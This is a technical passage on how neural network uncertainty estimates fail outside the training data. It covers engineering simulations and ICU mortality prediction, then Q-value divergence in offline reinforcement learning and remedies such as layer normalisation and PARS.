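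In a second test, the network predicted the airflow around wing sections at angles up to 2.5 degrees outside the training range. Tangsali and colleagues first scaled the uncertainties to match the errors inside that range. Outside it, the typical error was 4.7 times the stated uncertainty for the Gaussian process and 2.0 times for dropout. Dropout's figure was smaller partly because its predictions were already poor at familiar angles, which left less room for the error to grow. Although both methods' uncertainties were far too small outside the training range, they still identified many of the unfamiliar cases, with AUROC scores of 0.85 for the Gaussian process and 0.77 for dropout. Using only the epistemic part of the Gaussian process's uncertainty raised its score to 0.91.

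The crash test shows the reverse problem, large errors without higher uncertainty. The inputs were the thicknesses of 33 car parts, all within 20% of their normal values in both training and test designs. Two of the seven test crashes involved a strong rebound. On these two, the Gaussian process's error was 3.5 times as large as on the other five, but its uncertainty was no larger. For dropout, the error was 1.8 times as large and the uncertainty 11% smaller. These designs were not extreme in any single input, but with 33 inputs and only 135 training runs, hardly any new design lies strictly between the training designs, so the models were not simply interpolating either.

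Uncertainty estimates can also become wrong when engineers convert them into the quantity they need. The drag on a car is the sum of forces over its whole surface. Each member of an ensemble tends to err in the same direction over large areas, so its errors don't cancel in the sum. Computing the drag separately for each member gave a standard deviation 15 to 22 times as large as treating the points on the surface as independent. For dropout, the factor was only 1.1.

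### Patient records: one extreme value

The clearest match between the limit theorems and a practical test comes from an older medical study with ReLU networks. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained classifiers to predict whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using 588 features from their first 48 hours. The data came from two collections of American records, MIMIC-III with 21,139 stays and eICU with 38,072.

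Besides single ReLU networks, the study tested logistic regression, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, three kinds of ensemble and Bayes by Backprop, a form of variational inference. It also tested two methods that measure how unusual a record is without predicting death. Most classifiers predicted deaths about equally well, with an AUROC of about 0.84. Bayes by Backprop reached only 0.63 on MIMIC-III and 0.61 on eICU.

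The first test multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 in every test record, and repeated this for 100 features. For most methods, detection of the altered records got worse as the factor grew, whereas with a useful uncertainty estimate it would improve. Detection fell far below chance, so the classifiers were more confident about altered records than about real ones. This is the situation in Ulmer and Cinà's theorem about a single extreme feature.

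Logistic regression also failed. Its logit is linear, with no kinks, so unbounded linear growth is enough to cause the failure. The exceptions were the two methods that measure unusualness directly, along with Bayes by Backprop and the anchored ensemble, which ties each member to its own random starting weights. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that the anchored members disagreed more, which would keep the averaged confidence below 1. They attribute the success of Bayes by Backprop to underfitting, which is consistent with its poor predictions of death.

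In the second, more realistic test, they left one group of patients out of the training data, such as everyone with epilepsy or everyone admitted as an emergency, and checked whether the uncertainty could identify that group afterwards. It identified only newborns, whose records differed most from the rest. Even the two methods that measure how unusual an input is did poorly on many of the groups, perhaps because these patients' records were scattered among everyone else's. The limit theorems are of little help with such inputs, which have ordinary values in unfamiliar combinations.

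Failing to detect an unfamiliar group of patients can be dangerous. When emergency admissions in MIMIC-III were left out of training, detection of them was barely better than guessing, and the AUROC for predicting their deaths fell to between 0.71 and 0.74. Part of that drop may come from having less training data, since emergency admissions make up 87% of the records.

Networks can still predict well on unfamiliar inputs, though. In the third test, Ulmer and colleagues applied the classifiers trained on one collection to patients from the other. The two collections barely overlapped when plotted together, yet most networks predicted deaths in the new one as well as usual, with an AUROC of about 0.87. A perfect detector of unfamiliar records would have flagged nearly all of these patients.

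Hoffmann and Klein's more recent long-range predictions of Alzheimer's disease suggest that a classifier with uncertain weights need not fail when one feature is extreme.

### Reinforcement learning: a search for the highest error

In the applications so far, the unfamiliar inputs came from outside. In reinforcement learning from fixed data, the training algorithm itself seeks them out. The aim is to learn good behaviour from a record of past actions, such as a robot's movements, without trying anything new. A value network Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. For a recorded step with reward r and next state s′, its training target is

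r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over all possible next actions a′, and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

When reinforcement learning uses recorded data, the training target depends on the network's highest predicted value over all allowed actions, but the record contains only some of those actions. If the predictions keep rising in a straight line beyond the recorded actions, the maximum lies at the edge of the allowed range, where there is no data to correct it. The target is then too high, and training towards it raises the prediction at the recorded action. Because the network generalises, this also raises the prediction at the edge, and so the next target.

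A model with one weight shows the loop. Let Q(a) = wa for a single state, with actions between −1.5 and 1.5. The record contains only the action 1, and the reward is always 0, so the true value is 0. Take γ = 0.9 and start from w = 1. The action with the highest predicted value is 1.5, so the target is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, while the prediction at the recorded action is 1. With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.035. After 100 updates, the predicted value of the recorded action is about 31, and it keeps growing. With γ = 0.6, the first target would be 0.9, and w would shrink towards 0.

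Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, analysed this loop for ReLU networks with the neural tangent kernel K, which measures how far a correction at one input carries over to another. For one recorded input x, let x* be the next state combined with its best-looking action. The gap between prediction and target grows if

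γ K(x*, x) > K(x, x).

In the example, the left side is 1.35 and the right side is 1. For many recorded steps, the condition is expressed with a matrix, and training diverges if the matrix has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. In tests on simulated robots, a positive largest eigenvalue coincided with predicted values that eventually passed a million. The actions with the highest predicted values always moved to the border of the allowed range.

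The theory also predicts how fast the values grow. In a real network, the kernel grows with the weights, so the values can grow faster than exponentially. In one run with plain gradient descent, Yue and colleagues used steps 450 to 500 to correctly predict that the network would collapse at step 605. With the Adam optimiser, a three-layer network's values grew as the cube of the number of steps, as predicted. The analysis leaves out common safeguards, such as keeping the learned behaviour close to the recorded actions.

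Layer normalisation is a widely used remedy. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) justified it with a bound in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*. If the last hidden layer normalises its values before the ReLU, the output can't exceed the length of the final weight vector w. This assumes that the normalised values form a vector of length at most 1. Standard layer normalisation of n units gives a vector of length √n, so the bound should be √n times as large. Either bound limits the values only for fixed weights, and training can still increase the length of w, so the bound doesn't show by itself that the loop stops.

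The kernel gives a better explanation. K(x*, x) is at most √(K(x*, x*) K(x, x)). In the earlier example of a normalised network, K(x, x) is the same at every input, so K(x*, x) can't exceed K(x, x). Since γ is below 1, the condition for growth can't hold when there is a single recorded step. Yue and colleagues found that layer normalisation prevented divergence in practice, even with only 1% of the recorded steps.

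Ball and colleagues also found that layer normalisation stopped values from diverging in an agent that combined recorded data with new experience. Such an agent can try an action it has overrated and learn that it is bad. An agent that learns only from recorded data can't correct itself this way, so its values outside the data must be low enough as well as bounded. In a small test, *Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that layer normalisation made training faster and more stable on two fixed datasets, with three random seeds each.

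*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) studied the shape of the extrapolation separately from the feedback loop. It trained value networks using only actions in the dataset, so their targets did not include a maximum over actions. After training, it searched for the action with the highest predicted value. The table shows the average size of the selected actions as a share of the largest possible size.

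| Dataset | Recorded actions | Best-looking, plain network | Best-looking, layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopping robot | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Robotic hand with a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot, small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot, largest maze | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Layer normalisation hardly moved the actions the networks rated highest away from the edge. A bounded function can still rise all the way to the edge, and even a slight upward slope is enough to lead the search there. The table doesn't show how much the networks overrated these actions, and full force may be best for some movements.

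The paper's own method, PARS, combines layer normalisation with two other changes. The first multiplies all rewards by a large constant, which makes the network distinguish more finely between inputs, so that corrections at recorded actions have less effect on predictions for distant ones. The second adds artificial training examples at impossible actions, 100 to 1,000 times beyond the allowed range, and gives them the lowest possible value, so that the network's predicted values have to fall somewhere beyond the data. Placing these examples too close to the allowed range made the results worse.

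On the two datasets from the largest maze, PARS scored 66 and 51 out of 100, while the best scores among ten earlier methods were 22 and 14. On ordinary movement tasks, PARS averaged 77.3 and the best earlier method, SAC-N, averaged 76.3. SAC-N uses the lowest value estimate from a large ensemble of networks, so disagreement between the networks lowers an action's estimated value. This safeguard was effective on the movement tasks, but SAC-N scored 0 on every maze dataset.

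PARS's gains don't all come from better extrapolation. Its reward scaling and layer normalisation also raised the score of IQL, a method that never evaluates unrecorded actions during training, from 13 to 37 on one of the largest-maze datasets. Adding the penalty on impossible actions brought almost no further gain, as expected if IQL has little extrapolation error to correct.
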